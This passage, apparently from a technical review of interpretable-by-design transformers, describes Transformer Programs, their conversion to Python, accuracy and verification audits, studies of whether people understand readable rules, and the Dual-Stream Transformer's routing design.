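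### Training choices that are all or nothing

Gradient descent makes small changes to weights, but a head can't switch from reading one variable to reading another through small changes. Trying every program isn't possible either. In the 40-number model, the first head has $2^3 = 8$ possible gate settings and the second has $3^3 = 27$, and each predicate table has $10^{10}$ possible versions. The two heads together have about $2 \times 10^{22}$ combinations.

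So during training each choice is a blend. Every option $r$ has an adjustable score $\phi_r$, and a method called Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into proportions:

$$y_r = \frac{\exp\left((\phi_r + g_r)/\tau\right)}{\sum_s \exp\left((\phi_s + g_s)/\tau\right)}$$

The $g_r$ are fresh random numbers, so options with lower scores still get tried, and $\tau$ is a temperature. If the scores of two options differ by 1 after the noise is added, the blend is 58% of one and 42% of the other at a temperature of 3, but almost exactly 100% and 0% at 0.01. Friedman and colleagues lowered the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training, so the model began by mixing many programs and ended close to a single one. They treated the rows of the predicate tables and the hard attention the same way.

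At the end, they kept only the most probable option for every choice. The conversion to Python is then mechanical. Each predicate table becomes a function made of "if" statements, each feed-forward layer becomes a lookup table, and a short library supplies the nearest-match rule. The software also merges branches that give the same result and deletes those that can never run. For one task, this shortened the program from 9,975 lines to 892.

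### A program with two heads

The smallest example is a task in which letters and numbers alternate and the text ends with a letter. If that letter appeared earlier, the model should output the number that followed it, so the answer to "a1b2b2a" is 1. If the letter is new, the model should output "unknown". Friedman and colleagues trained the 40-number model on this task, and the gates settled as follows:

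| Head | Query reads | Key reads | Value reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | position | position | token |
| Second layer | token | output of the first head | token |

The first head's predicate table matches position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on, so its output is a new variable containing the previous token. The second head compares the current token with that variable. In simplified Python, its predicate is

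```python
def second_head_matches(current, previous):
    if current == "a": return previous == "a"
    if current == "b": return previous == "b"
    # and likewise for "c" and "d"
```

At the final "a" of "a1b2b2a", the second head attends to the "1", the only earlier token that follows an "a", and copies it. A head that does this is called an induction head. If the last letter is new, nothing matches, so the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which the classifier can translate as "unknown". The program was correct on every test example.

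The code contains an exception to that summary at position 9, where the first head attends to position 0 instead of position 8. Position 9 is the last possible position in this task, so no later position reads what the head writes there, and there was no strong training pressure to correct it. Such an exception would be hard to notice in an ordinary model, where attention weights vary from text to text.

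### How well the programs perform

Friedman and colleagues next used the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to demonstrate RASP. The inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the text | 99.79 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100.0 | 160 |
| Count the distinct tokens that occur equally often ("double histogram") | 98.40 | 423 |
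| Sort | 99.83 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 733 |

These percentages measure accuracy on single output tokens. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) found that this accuracy can be high even when complete answers are wrong. Counting is also partly built into the architecture. Without counting heads and the feed-forward layers that read their output, accuracy fell to 83% on the first counting task and 56% on the second.

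Standard transformers did better than Transformer Programs on most of the tasks. When Friedman and colleagues increased both the maximum length and the vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but Transformer Programs declined much more. In the hardest setting, they were over 50 percentage points behind.

The restrictions could be to blame because no allowed program solves the task, or because training fails to find one that does. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, because they can write a perfect program by hand for many of these tasks. To reverse a text, for example, one head finds the end of the text, a feed-forward layer works out which position to copy from, and a second head copies. They set some parts of a model to this solution, left the others random, and trained each arrangement three times on texts of up to 16 tokens.

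| Part left random, besides the inside of the feed-forward layer and the classifier | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Variables read by the feed-forward layer | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| First head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| First head's gates | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Second head's gates | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
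| Everything | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

They conclude that the model fails if any part of either attention layer starts out random. That is too strong, because one run reached 99.1% when the first head's predicate started out random. But no run reached 45% when either head's gates did. A head is readable because of the choice of which variable it reads, and that choice is also one of the hardest things to learn in training.

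Some restrictions limit what a program can express. A person writing a sorting program in RASP would let each token select all the smaller ones, but a predicate table with a single 1 per row makes this difficult. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several 1s per row in preliminary tests, but performance was similar and the programs were harder to understand, so they kept the restriction.

#### What the learned programs look like

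A model that sorted with over 99% accuracy was converted into about 300 lines of Python, not counting the classifier's weights. The program is a collection of heuristics. One first-layer head looks for a "1" from positions near the start of the text and for a "4" from later positions. Finding a "1" makes the model more likely to output "1" in the first two places, which is reasonable for short texts but is not a method of sorting. Across tasks, the best programs also used more parts than a person would need. Weiss and colleagues' solutions for sorting and reversing use two layers with one head each, while the learned ones had three layers with eight heads each.

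On language tasks, Transformer Programs roughly matched standard transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained on the same data. The simple method in the table gives each word its most common label regardless of context in the first task, and ignores word order in the others.

| Task | Simple method | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organisations (F1 score) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
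| Classifying questions (% correct) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (% correct) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective sentences (% correct) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topics (% correct) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The last three rows are weak evidence about attention, since a method that ignores word order comes within about two points of both models. Classifying questions depends more on context, and the standard transformer was three points ahead on that task. The name-finding result is more encouraging, although the standard transformer in that comparison was small and learned the task from only about 14,000 sentences.

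In the name-finding program, one head copies a variable called "var3" from the previous word. When its value is V03, the model is more likely to label the current word as a place. This rule makes sense because V03 covers words such as "at", "In" and "Saturday", and place names often follow prepositions. Other values are harder to interpret. V02 covers "Bank", "York" and "Commission" along with the markers for the start and end of a sentence, and V08 covers "second", "told" and "spokesman". The gate identifies exactly which variable the head reads, but someone still has to go through lists of words to work out what the variable means. Friedman and colleagues accept that for harder tasks the program is better understood as many separate features than as one algorithm.

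### Blending rules with scores

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tried to recover some of the lost performance. It kept the separate variables and one-hot gates but changed the training and the two kinds of head.

In training, the model moves gradually from Gumbel-Softmax to a related function, sparsemax, which can set an option's share to exactly zero. In the categorical heads, a second attention pattern based on real-valued scores supplements the predicate table:

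$$A = g\,A_{\text{predicate}} + (1 - g)\,A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network computes $g$, a number between 0 and 1, from the distance between the predicate's attention pattern and a reference pattern. The head is meant to rely on its rule when the rule is clear and on the scores otherwise. Lai-Dang and colleagues add information about position to the values in the counting heads, so the outputs no longer have to be whole numbers.

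Accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.8% on listing tokens by frequency, and from 66.8% to 91.8% on the double histogram. The 66.8% comes from Lai-Dang and colleagues' own re-run of the older method, for which Friedman and colleagues had originally reported 98.4% on this task. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples per task, while Friedman and colleagues used 16,000. On the other five RASP tasks, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 points. Longer inputs remained a problem. When input length and vocabulary size both rose from 8 to 16, accuracy on reversing fell from 99.99% to 59.35%, and accuracy on sorting fell less, to 87.6%.

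The clearest change was in program length. The program for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827 and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. Lai-Dang and colleagues use the number of lines as a measure of interpretability, but a shorter program isn't always easier to understand. In one of their examples, positions 0, 3 and 4 attend to position 7, while 1, 2 and 5 attend to position 6. Grouping the positions this way takes fewer lines than writing a separate rule for each, but the rules are no easier to explain.

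The blend also makes the code a less accurate description of the model. Unless $g$ is exactly 0 or 1, the head's output mixes two patterns, and a predicate function describes only one of them. Lai-Dang and colleagues extract the predicates much as before and argue that the scores influence which predicates the model learns. Their printed excerpts include the predicates and the nearest-match rule, but not $g$ or the scores. They report no test of how often the extracted program and the trained model give the same answer, so the two may not be equivalent.

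### Recovering formulas from numbers

Categories are a poor fit for arithmetic, where a quantity may have any value. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer for such cases in *Weights to Code*. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. Each component still uses one-hot selection for its inputs and appends its output to the list, but the model has no categories or predicate tables.

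A head reads one number for its query and one for its key, expands each into a longer vector, and compares them. It attends to one position and copies a number from there unchanged. Small feed-forward networks do all the arithmetic, each usually reading two numbers and writing one. The model outputs a weighted sum of everything in the stream.

Software can't list every possible input when the inputs are continuous, so Zhang and colleagues infer what each part does from its behaviour. They use validation data to test whether a head always attends a fixed number of positions back, or whether it selects the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each small network, they record inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits the data. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula until only the input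 tokens are left. As they go, they drop variables with very small output weights.

One task is to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Writing $x_t$ for the current bit and $x_{t-1}$ for the previous one, the extracted program computes

$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

and outputs $-0.56\,v + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$, once two identical copies of the previous bit are combined. Multiplying this out gives about $0.99\,(x_t + x_{t-1}) - 2.00\,x_t x_{t-1} + 0.01$. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to

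$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2\,x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Nobody would guess this from the numbers 3.57 and 0.41, so the simplification adds a good deal of readability.

After rounding, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks, solved 21. Accuracy was lowest on dividing by three (67%) and a physics task called "magnetic" (2%), and MIPS had also failed on both. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't represent. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies only to problems that suited the method.

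A model can fail to learn a task if its parts read too few variables. A small model whose networks read two numbers each could not learn to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, but it succeeded when each network could read three. Zhang and colleagues also expect that combining information from many positions could require more layers as the text gets longer. When a model had more heads and networks than the task required, several parts learned the same operation, and the programs for three tasks were between 78 and 96 lines long. Penalising large output weights shortened them to between 22 and 42 lines.

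They also showed that one task can have several correct programs. In a simulation of a spring, the model normally learned $y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$, which follows from the first formula by substitution. Both formulas give the right answers, so matching outputs is a weak test here too.

### Exact conversion and approximate recovery

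Friedman and colleagues' Python program computes the same function as their final model, because it lists what every component does for every input that component can receive. This guarantee holds only after training, once each choice has been reduced to its most probable option, and doesn't cover the blended model that existed during training. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the blended and reduced models in their own design. They found that forcing every choice to a single option still hurt predictions after the blended model had learned the task, and stopped doing so only later.

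The Discrete Transformer's programs are less closely tied to the model, because the method fits formulas to recorded inputs and outputs. A formula could match all of them and still be wrong on other inputs. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the earlier work "faithful forward decompilation" and their own "abstract program recovery". In return, their method gives one line of algebra where the exact method gives several hundred lines of rules.

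A similar trade-off appears in transformers with no constraints on what heads read. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite an ordinary small transformer as a program in a variant of RASP. The program is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation. But every route through the residual stream becomes a separate variable, so the program's size grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove the parts that seem not to matter and replace learned tables with simple rules where they can. They accept the simplified program as faithful if it makes the same predictions as the model, at every position that counts, on at least 90% of inputs.

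This often produced short, recognisable programs, such as one that copies text using an induction head. It worked for models that could handle longer texts than they had seen in training, but not for the others. Some ordinary transformers evidently learn something close to a simple program without being forced to, at least on small formal tasks. The constraints in a Transformer Program guarantee that an exact program exists, but not that it is simple.

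Exactness matters most when someone wants to prove something about a model. Software can check that some properties of a program hold for all inputs. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) do this for C-RASP, another relative of RASP, in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*. Whatever the software proves about a program is also true of the network if the program is an exact conversion, but it may not hold for the network if the two agree on only 90% of inputs.

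## Does a readable program show what the model gets wrong?

The Python code extracted from a Transformer Program reproduces whatever the final model computes, including its mistakes. Whether a reader can find those mistakes depends on three separate claims. The first is that the code is readable, so every line has a definite meaning and a debugger can step through it. The second is that the code matches the model, giving the same output on every input. The third is that a person understands the code well enough to predict what it will do on a new input and explain why. Friedman and colleagues designed their method to guarantee that the code is readable and, after training, that it matches the model, but they acknowledge that the programs can still be "complicated and non-intuitive".

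Early evidence on whether people can understand these programs came from a 2024 student project, *Learning Transformer Programs even better*. Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues repeated the RASP experiments with a wider range of model sizes and included a new task, adding one- or two-digit numbers. Accuracy on listing tokens by frequency rose from the original 75.69% to 83.14%, and sorting reached 100%. But they found the logic hard to follow in the sorting program of about 300 lines that Friedman and colleagues had described. They also couldn't trace information through their own programs well enough to draw conclusions, though they thought more experience with RASP might have helped.

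In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a much larger audit, for which they trained 2,160 models on nine tasks. For each task, they used 48 configurations with one to four layers and varying numbers of heads and feed-forward layers, and trained each configuration from five random starting points, or seeds.

### Scoring whole answers

Earlier studies had counted correct tokens. Lee and colleagues also counted complete answers, where a single wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. These are the scores of the best model they selected for each task:

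| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Complete answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs (histogram) | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| List tokens by frequency (frequency ranking) | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
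| Addition with letters marking each digit's place | 91.52 | 39.66 |

Some drop from token accuracy to whole-answer accuracy is unavoidable. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of seven tokens right, it would get only 48% of complete answers right. For frequency ranking and addition, the token score was also inflated because it counted filler. The output has as many positions as the input, so for 19 + 22 the model fills two positions with digits and three with a filler token. One of the addition programs outputs 31 instead of 41, so if it gets the filler right, it still gets four of the five tokens right.

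The table shows selected models, and other seeds often did much worse. Three of the five addition seeds got no complete answers right, and on the double histogram the seeds ranged from 32.0% to 97.5%. The student projects' results had varied similarly. With the settings that Friedman and colleagues reported as best for the double histogram, Oosterlaar and colleagues got 99.67% of tokens right, while Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues got 64.11% in another student project, *Reproduction Blog*.

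### A correct count with no label

The histogram program scored perfectly on its test set, but it fails when the input is seven 4s. It outputs 6 at every position instead of 7.

The code shows where the error arises. A counting head matches each 4 with every 4, including itself, and the program adds up the matches and correctly gets 7. But the final classifier's table of weights has columns only for the answers 1 to 6, so the program can't output 7.

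The software had taken the list of possible answers from the training data, which contained no example with a count of seven. With six symbols there are 279,936 possible inputs of length seven, and only six of them repeat one symbol throughout. A random set of 20,000 examples could easily contain none of those six.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

The error in the frequency ranking program is harder to describe. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, since 4 appears four times, 3 twice and 1 once. The program outputs 4, 4, 1.

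One head correctly counts four 4s. At the second output position, the classifier multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer, about −2.15 for "3" and −0.36 for "4". The count therefore lowers the score of the right answer, "3", much more than that of the wrong answer, "4".

Lee and colleagues later trained another program with more data and more examples of tied counts. It outputs 4, 1, 1 for the same input. The table gives the scores at the second position in both programs, where the right answer is 3:

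| Contribution to the score | First program, answer 3 | First program, answer 4 | Later program, answer 3 | Later program, answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else combined | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| One correct count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

In the first program, the right answer would win by 0.097 without the count, but including it makes the wrong answer win by about 7. In the later program, a different head correctly counts two 3s, and the classifier uses that count as evidence against 3 and for 1. The answer "4" is only 0.005 behind "1", so the later program nearly repeats the original mistake.

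This only partly explains the two errors. "Everything else combined" puts the output of most of a 96-component program into one number. The count also feeds into later components, so removing the head might not have the effect the table suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that isolating a term in the score is not the same as ablating it.

### The trained model and the extracted program

Lee and colleagues separately tested the "soft" model, which still has the blended choices used in training; the "hard" model, which has a single option for each choice; and the Python program.

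An extracted program can be much less accurate than the model it came from. At epoch 71 of 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), one soft model learning addition got 90.50% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from the same weights got all the digits right for 14.16% of 5,000 sums. The program's test was easier because it checked only the digits, while the model's test also checked the filler tokens, so the difference in scoring can't explain the gap.

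A likely cause is that the blends were still far from a single choice. If the temperature followed the usual schedule, it was about 1.3 at that point, so two options whose scores differed by 1 would have been blended roughly 68 to 32. Later components had learned to work with such blends, but extraction replaced each blend with its highest-weighted option.

Continuing the training didn't solve the problem. The model had to adapt to sharper choices as the temperature fell, and it finished with 56.12% of complete answers right. On the double histogram, all five seeds scored above 99.89% while their choices were still soft, but their final scores were 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

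Image classifiers built from logic gates have the same problem. In the networks that Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) studied in *Mind the Gap*, each unit learns which of 16 gates to be. These units also start as blends of gates, and fixing each one to its most probable gate reduced accuracy by about 3%. Yousefi and colleagues cut this gap by 98% by adding random noise and making each unit use a single gate to compute outputs during training, while still using the blend to work out how to adjust the weights. Friedman and colleagues already add the noise, but their model computes with blends during training. Lee and colleagues tried other changes, with mixed results. On frequency ranking, where Adaptive Transformer Programs had originally improved accuracy, their implementation averaged 65.0% of tokens correct, against 81.8% for the ordinary training method.

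The accuracy of a soft model is therefore no guide to how good its code will be.

### Checking every input

Sampled tests can miss rare failures, so Lee and colleagues looked for these with formal verification. They used existing software to translate the hard model's weights and the task definition into logical constraints. A solver called Z3 then searched for an input of a given length on which the model's output broke the definition. When it found one, the researchers ran the Python program on that input and counted it as a failure only if the program gave a wrong answer. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the model is correct for that length, provided that the translation is accurate and the definition is complete. The definition for frequency ranking was incomplete because it didn't check the order of tied values.

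Verification found errors in programs that had looked almost perfect. A reversal program with 99.96% of tokens correct turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. A sorting program with a perfect test score turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s.

The solver becomes slow even on short inputs. It took about 100 minutes to check the double histogram program on inputs of length six, and it hadn't finished after eight hours on inputs of length seven. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of length seven and found no errors.

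They did the same for the histogram task, which has 335,922 possible inputs of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. A second model, the same size as the one that failed on seven 4s, got 42 of them wrong, or about one in 8,000. A random test of 2,000 inputs would probably miss all 42. The missing label "7" explains only six of these errors. In the other 36, some symbol appears six times, and "6" was an available label.

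Lee and colleagues then retrained the model from five seeds, choosing 45% of the training examples to contain large counts. All five new models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. This doesn't establish that they are correct on longer inputs.

The same approach worked poorly for sorting. Adding examples with many repeated values fixed the failures on inputs made of six identical values, but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures of examples, one model sorted every input correctly.

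Only narrower checks are possible on larger models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a verified circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The researchers first replaced some of the model's attention heads with programs. The circuit has three edges, and the check covers 1,280 prompts.

### What reading the code contributed

In both case studies, tracing the code showed that the counts were right and that the errors arose in how the classifier used them. From the outputs alone, the histogram program appeared to have miscounted, because it output six for seven 4s, and the other program appeared to have ranked the counts wrongly, because it listed 4 twice. An analyst of an ordinary transformer would need ablations or similar experiments to locate the errors. Tracing the code also suggested a fix for the histogram program, since examples with a count of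 seven would add the missing label.

Other repairs depended less on reading the code. Lee and colleagues decided to train on more ties after studying which frequency rankings were wrong, and traced the code only afterwards. For addition, they changed the mix of number lengths and more than doubled the amount of data requested, which raised the share of complete answers from 2.73% to 58.48%. Further changes raised it to 76.30%. A researcher could make much the same repairs to an ordinary model using a list of its errors.

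No one worked out how the frequency ranking programs, each more than 2,000 lines of Python, operate as a whole. Lee and colleagues explain particular wrong answers but say they did not recover the full algorithm.

Correct answers can be hard to explain too. When the input is seven 4s, the retrained histogram program counts seven at each position and then adds the seven counts to get 49. The first count favours the answer "6" by about 16 points, but the total of 49 favours "7" by about 90, which outweighs everything else. This arithmetic is easy to follow for a single input, but it is a strange way to report a count, and it took the exhaustive test to show that it works on every short input.

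### Whether people understand exact rules

Experiments with other kinds of readable rules suggest that this difficulty is common. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people short logical rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether following the rules would always lead to a win. The rules were exact and contained at most 49 symbols. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did worst on rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Translating the rules into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal logic did somewhat better.

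Correctly predicting a model's output also doesn't prove that someone understands the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlights meant to mark the parts that a simulated AI had used to classify them. Even when the highlights were completely accurate, only some participants could predict the AI's decisions well, and some of these participants described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

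Readable models can make errors harder to spot. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with two inputs could anticipate its predictions more easily. But in most of the experiments, people who saw the formula were less likely to correct it when it greatly overpriced an unusual apartment, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms.

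Most of the participants in these studies were not specialists, and none were reading Transformer Programs, so the results may not carry over to researchers with a debugger. The apartment study also found that the disadvantage nearly disappeared when a note pointed out which apartments were unusual. Lee and colleagues had similar help with the histogram program, because verification gave them an input on which it failed. They then read the few lines of code that handled that input.

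## What does keeping attention and feed-forward outputs apart make visible, and at what cost?

Transformer Programs give every variable its own place in the residual stream, which takes too much room for ordinary text. The Dual-Stream Transformer, a looser design, keeps softmax attention and long vectors and divides the stream into just two parts, a token stream and a context stream. Kerce and Fox trained small language models of this kind on a curated set of grade-school materials on mathematics, science and reading comprehension. The models have six layers, six heads per layer and 516 numbers in each stream. The setup they describe has about 23 million parameters, although the paper's headline figure is 29 million.

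### Two running totals

Only attention adds to the token stream, which starts from the embeddings, and only feed-forward layers add to the context stream, which starts at zero. Leaving normalisation aside, each layer makes two updates:

$$x_{\text{tok}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{tok}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\left(x_{\text{tok}}^{(\ell)} + x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)},\; x_{\text{tok}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{FFN}\left(x_{\text{tok}}^{(\ell+1)} + x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

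The first input to Attn supplies the queries and keys, and the second supplies the values. After the last layer, the model adds the two streams and computes the logits from the sum.

An analyst could keep the same two totals for any transformer by recording every output and summing the attention and feed-forward outputs separately. The architecture restricts the model only through the second input to Attn, which supplies the values and excludes everything the feed-forward layers wrote. Queries, keys, feed-forward layers and logits all use the sum of the two streams, as in an ordinary model.

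The value of a head in the seventh layer is therefore a sum of seven terms (the embedding and six attention outputs) instead of 13. The score that determines where the head attends still has 169 terms.

The shorter sum limits what heads can copy. Suppose a feed-forward layer computes, at the word "Sally", that this is an aunt's name. No head can copy that result to a later position. The result can make a head attend more strongly to "Sally", but the head still copies only from the token stream.

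Keeping the two outputs apart also lets an analyst divide the contents of the token stream exactly among the words of the text, because the stream depends linearly on the embeddings once the attention weights and normalisation are fixed at their recorded values. Elhage and colleagues could do this for a whole model only if the model had no feed-forward layers.

### The choice of where to attend

Queries and keys come from unrestricted matrices that read all 516 numbers of the combined stream. Kerce and Fox argue that this is acceptable because queries and keys produce only attention weights, while the content passes through the values.

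But attention weights can carry information too. If one earlier position holds "yes" and another holds "no", a head can answer a question by copying one or the other. The feed-forward layers could compute the whole answer, and the token stream would still contain only copied words. Tracing the "yes" back to its source would be correct but would explain very little, because the queries and keys determined which word was copied.

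### Freezing the token stream

In a stricter mode, the token stream never changes. Attention and feed-forward layers both write to the context stream, an update that Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, write as

$$x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell+1)} = x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}\left(x_{\text{tok}}^{(0)} + x_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)},\; x_{\text{tok}}^{(0)}\right) + \mathrm{FFN}(\cdot)$$

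Every head in every layer now takes its values from the original embeddings, so the value has a single term. A head can't pass on what an earlier head moved, which rules out the "virtual attention heads" of ordinary transformers. Induction heads are still possible. The previous-token head writes "Aunt" into the context stream at "Sally", and the induction head matches it there through its key and copies the embedding of "Sally" as its value.

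Kerce and Fox call this the most interpretable mode because attention patterns show directly which source tokens influence each position. That is true of the content a head copies, but other tokens can still influence the position by changing where the head attends. Freezing also no longer separates attention outputs from feed-forward outputs, which accumulate in one stream, as in an ordinary transformer.

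The input used to compute attention values matters more than the number of streams. A later paper, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026), also freezes the token stream, but its appendix equations compute values from the combined stream. Every part of the model then reads the sum of the two streams, which changes from layer to layer exactly as an ordinary residual stream does. If the code follows those equations, the frozen model is a standard transformer with its embedding stored separately.

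### Normalising each head's numbers separately

The designs also divide each stream into six slices of 86 numbers, one for each head. Ordinary layer normalisation would use one average and one spread for all 516 numbers, but the Dual-Stream Transformer computes them for each slice:

$$\mathrm{CLN}(x)_h = \gamma_h \cdot \frac{x_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h} + \beta_h$$

Here $x_h$ is the slice for head $h$, $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are its average and spread, and $\gamma_h$ and $\beta_h$ are a learned scale and shift.

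Normalising each slice separately partly solves the problem that removing one source changes the size of all the others, because the removal now changes the spread only in the slices that source wrote to. However, the components lose any information in the relative sizes of the slices, since doubling every number in a slice leaves its normalised copy the same. The isolation also ends at the output, where the model applies an ordinary layer normalisation to the whole vector before computing its logits.

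### Four ways to mix heads

Slices stay separate only if the matrices that read and write them do not mix them. Kerce and Fox define four kinds of matrix and apply them to the values, the attention output and the two steps of the feed-forward layer.

| Mixing | What each output slice can contain | Weights, for six slices of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The same input slice, unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Any linear function of the same input slice | 6 × 86² = 44,376 |
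| Kronecker | A weighted sum of whole input slices | 6² = 36 |
| Dense | Any linear function of all 516 numbers | 516² = 266,256 |

Kronecker mixing takes its name from a matrix product. It gives each pair of slices a single weight, which multiplies all 86 numbers alike.

Kronecker mixing can't approximate everything that independent mixing can do, although Kerce and Fox present the four kinds as a ladder, in the order of the table, where each can approximate everything the kinds above it can do. In a model with two slices of two numbers each, an independent matrix can swap the two numbers in the first slice and leave the second slice alone, which turns (1, 0 | 0, 0) into (0, 1 | 0, 0). Kronecker mixing can only multiply the first slice by some weight $w$ and add a multiple of the second slice. Since the second slice is zero, the first becomes ($w$, 0), and its second number stays at 0 instead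 of 1 whatever the value of $w$.

Independent mixing can't reproduce Kronecker mixing either. It mixes numbers only within a slice, so it can't move the first slice into the second, which Kronecker mixing can do because it combines slices. The two overlap only when each slice stays in place and is multiplied by a single number.

The word "independent" also overstates how isolated the heads are. Heads with this kind of mixing are isolated only in the content they move, although Kerce and Fox say that they operate in isolation. Head 1 can write to its own slice, and head 4 in the next layer can read that slice through its query or key and attend to a different position as a result. An induction head can form in this way even when every value, output and feed-forward matrix is independent.

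### Reading the routing tables

With Kronecker mixing, each layer has a 6×6 table of weights for its values and another for its outputs. Write $V_{hg}$ for the weight that head $h$ gives to slice $g$ when it forms its value, and $O_{kh}$ for the weight with which its result enters slice $k$. What attention writes to slice $k$ at position $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{out}_{k,i} = \sum_{h=1}^{6} O_{kh} \sum_{j \le i} A^{h}_{ij} \sum_{g=1}^{6} V_{hg}\, \hat{x}_{g,j}$$

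where $\hat{x}_{g,j}$ is the normalised slice $g$ of the token stream at position $j$.

In this design, a head's OV circuit depends on 12 numbers, six for reading and six for writing, plus the learned scale and shift in the normalisation. An ordinary head of the same size has 88,752 weights in its value and output matrices. Attention can only add the fifth number in one slice to the fifth number in another, whatever that number represents.

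Kerce and Fox plotted all 12 tables from one model. In the first layers, the weights were fairly uniform and close to 1. Stronger connections between particular heads appeared in the middle layers, and the last layers had the largest weights, about 3.5. Head 0 (they count from zero) stood out in both kinds of table, with strong inputs from several sources and broad outputs. They call it a routing hub and suggest that it combines information from more specialised heads.

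A weight of 3.5 in an output table means that the head's result is multiplied by 3.5 when it is added to that slice, whatever the text. The result could still be small, go unused by later components, or have no effect on the predictions.

Even the size of one weight means little by itself. Doubling the six weights that head 0 uses to read and halving the six it uses to write doesn't change what the model computes, because only the products $O_{kh}V_{hg}$ affect the output. Head 0 is prominent in both tables, so this trade-off alone doesn't explain the hub, but it does make a single bright cell hard to interpret.

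The labels need care as well. Kerce and Fox describe every cell as a flow from one head to another. In the value table, however, the source is a slice of the token stream, and after the first layer each slice holds part of the embedding plus a blend of what several heads wrote. The sources are mixed together again, this time within a slice. To find how strongly head $j$ in one layer feeds the value of head $i$ in the next, an analyst has to combine two tables:

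$$\sum_{k=1}^{6} V^{(2)}_{ik}\, O^{(1)}_{kj}$$

Large weights can cancel in this sum. If head $j$ writes to two slices with weights 2 and −2, and head $i$ reads both with weight 1, the total is 2 − 2 = 0. All four connections are clearly visible, but head $i$ receives no net input from head $j$ through them, apart from differences that normalisation introduces between the slices.

The direct way to test the hub would be to change its weights in the tables and see which predictions get worse, but Kerce and Fox report no such experiment. It would be useful because, in the Slot-Stack model, the sizes of the weights did not match the effects of removing them.

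#### Routing in models with several streams

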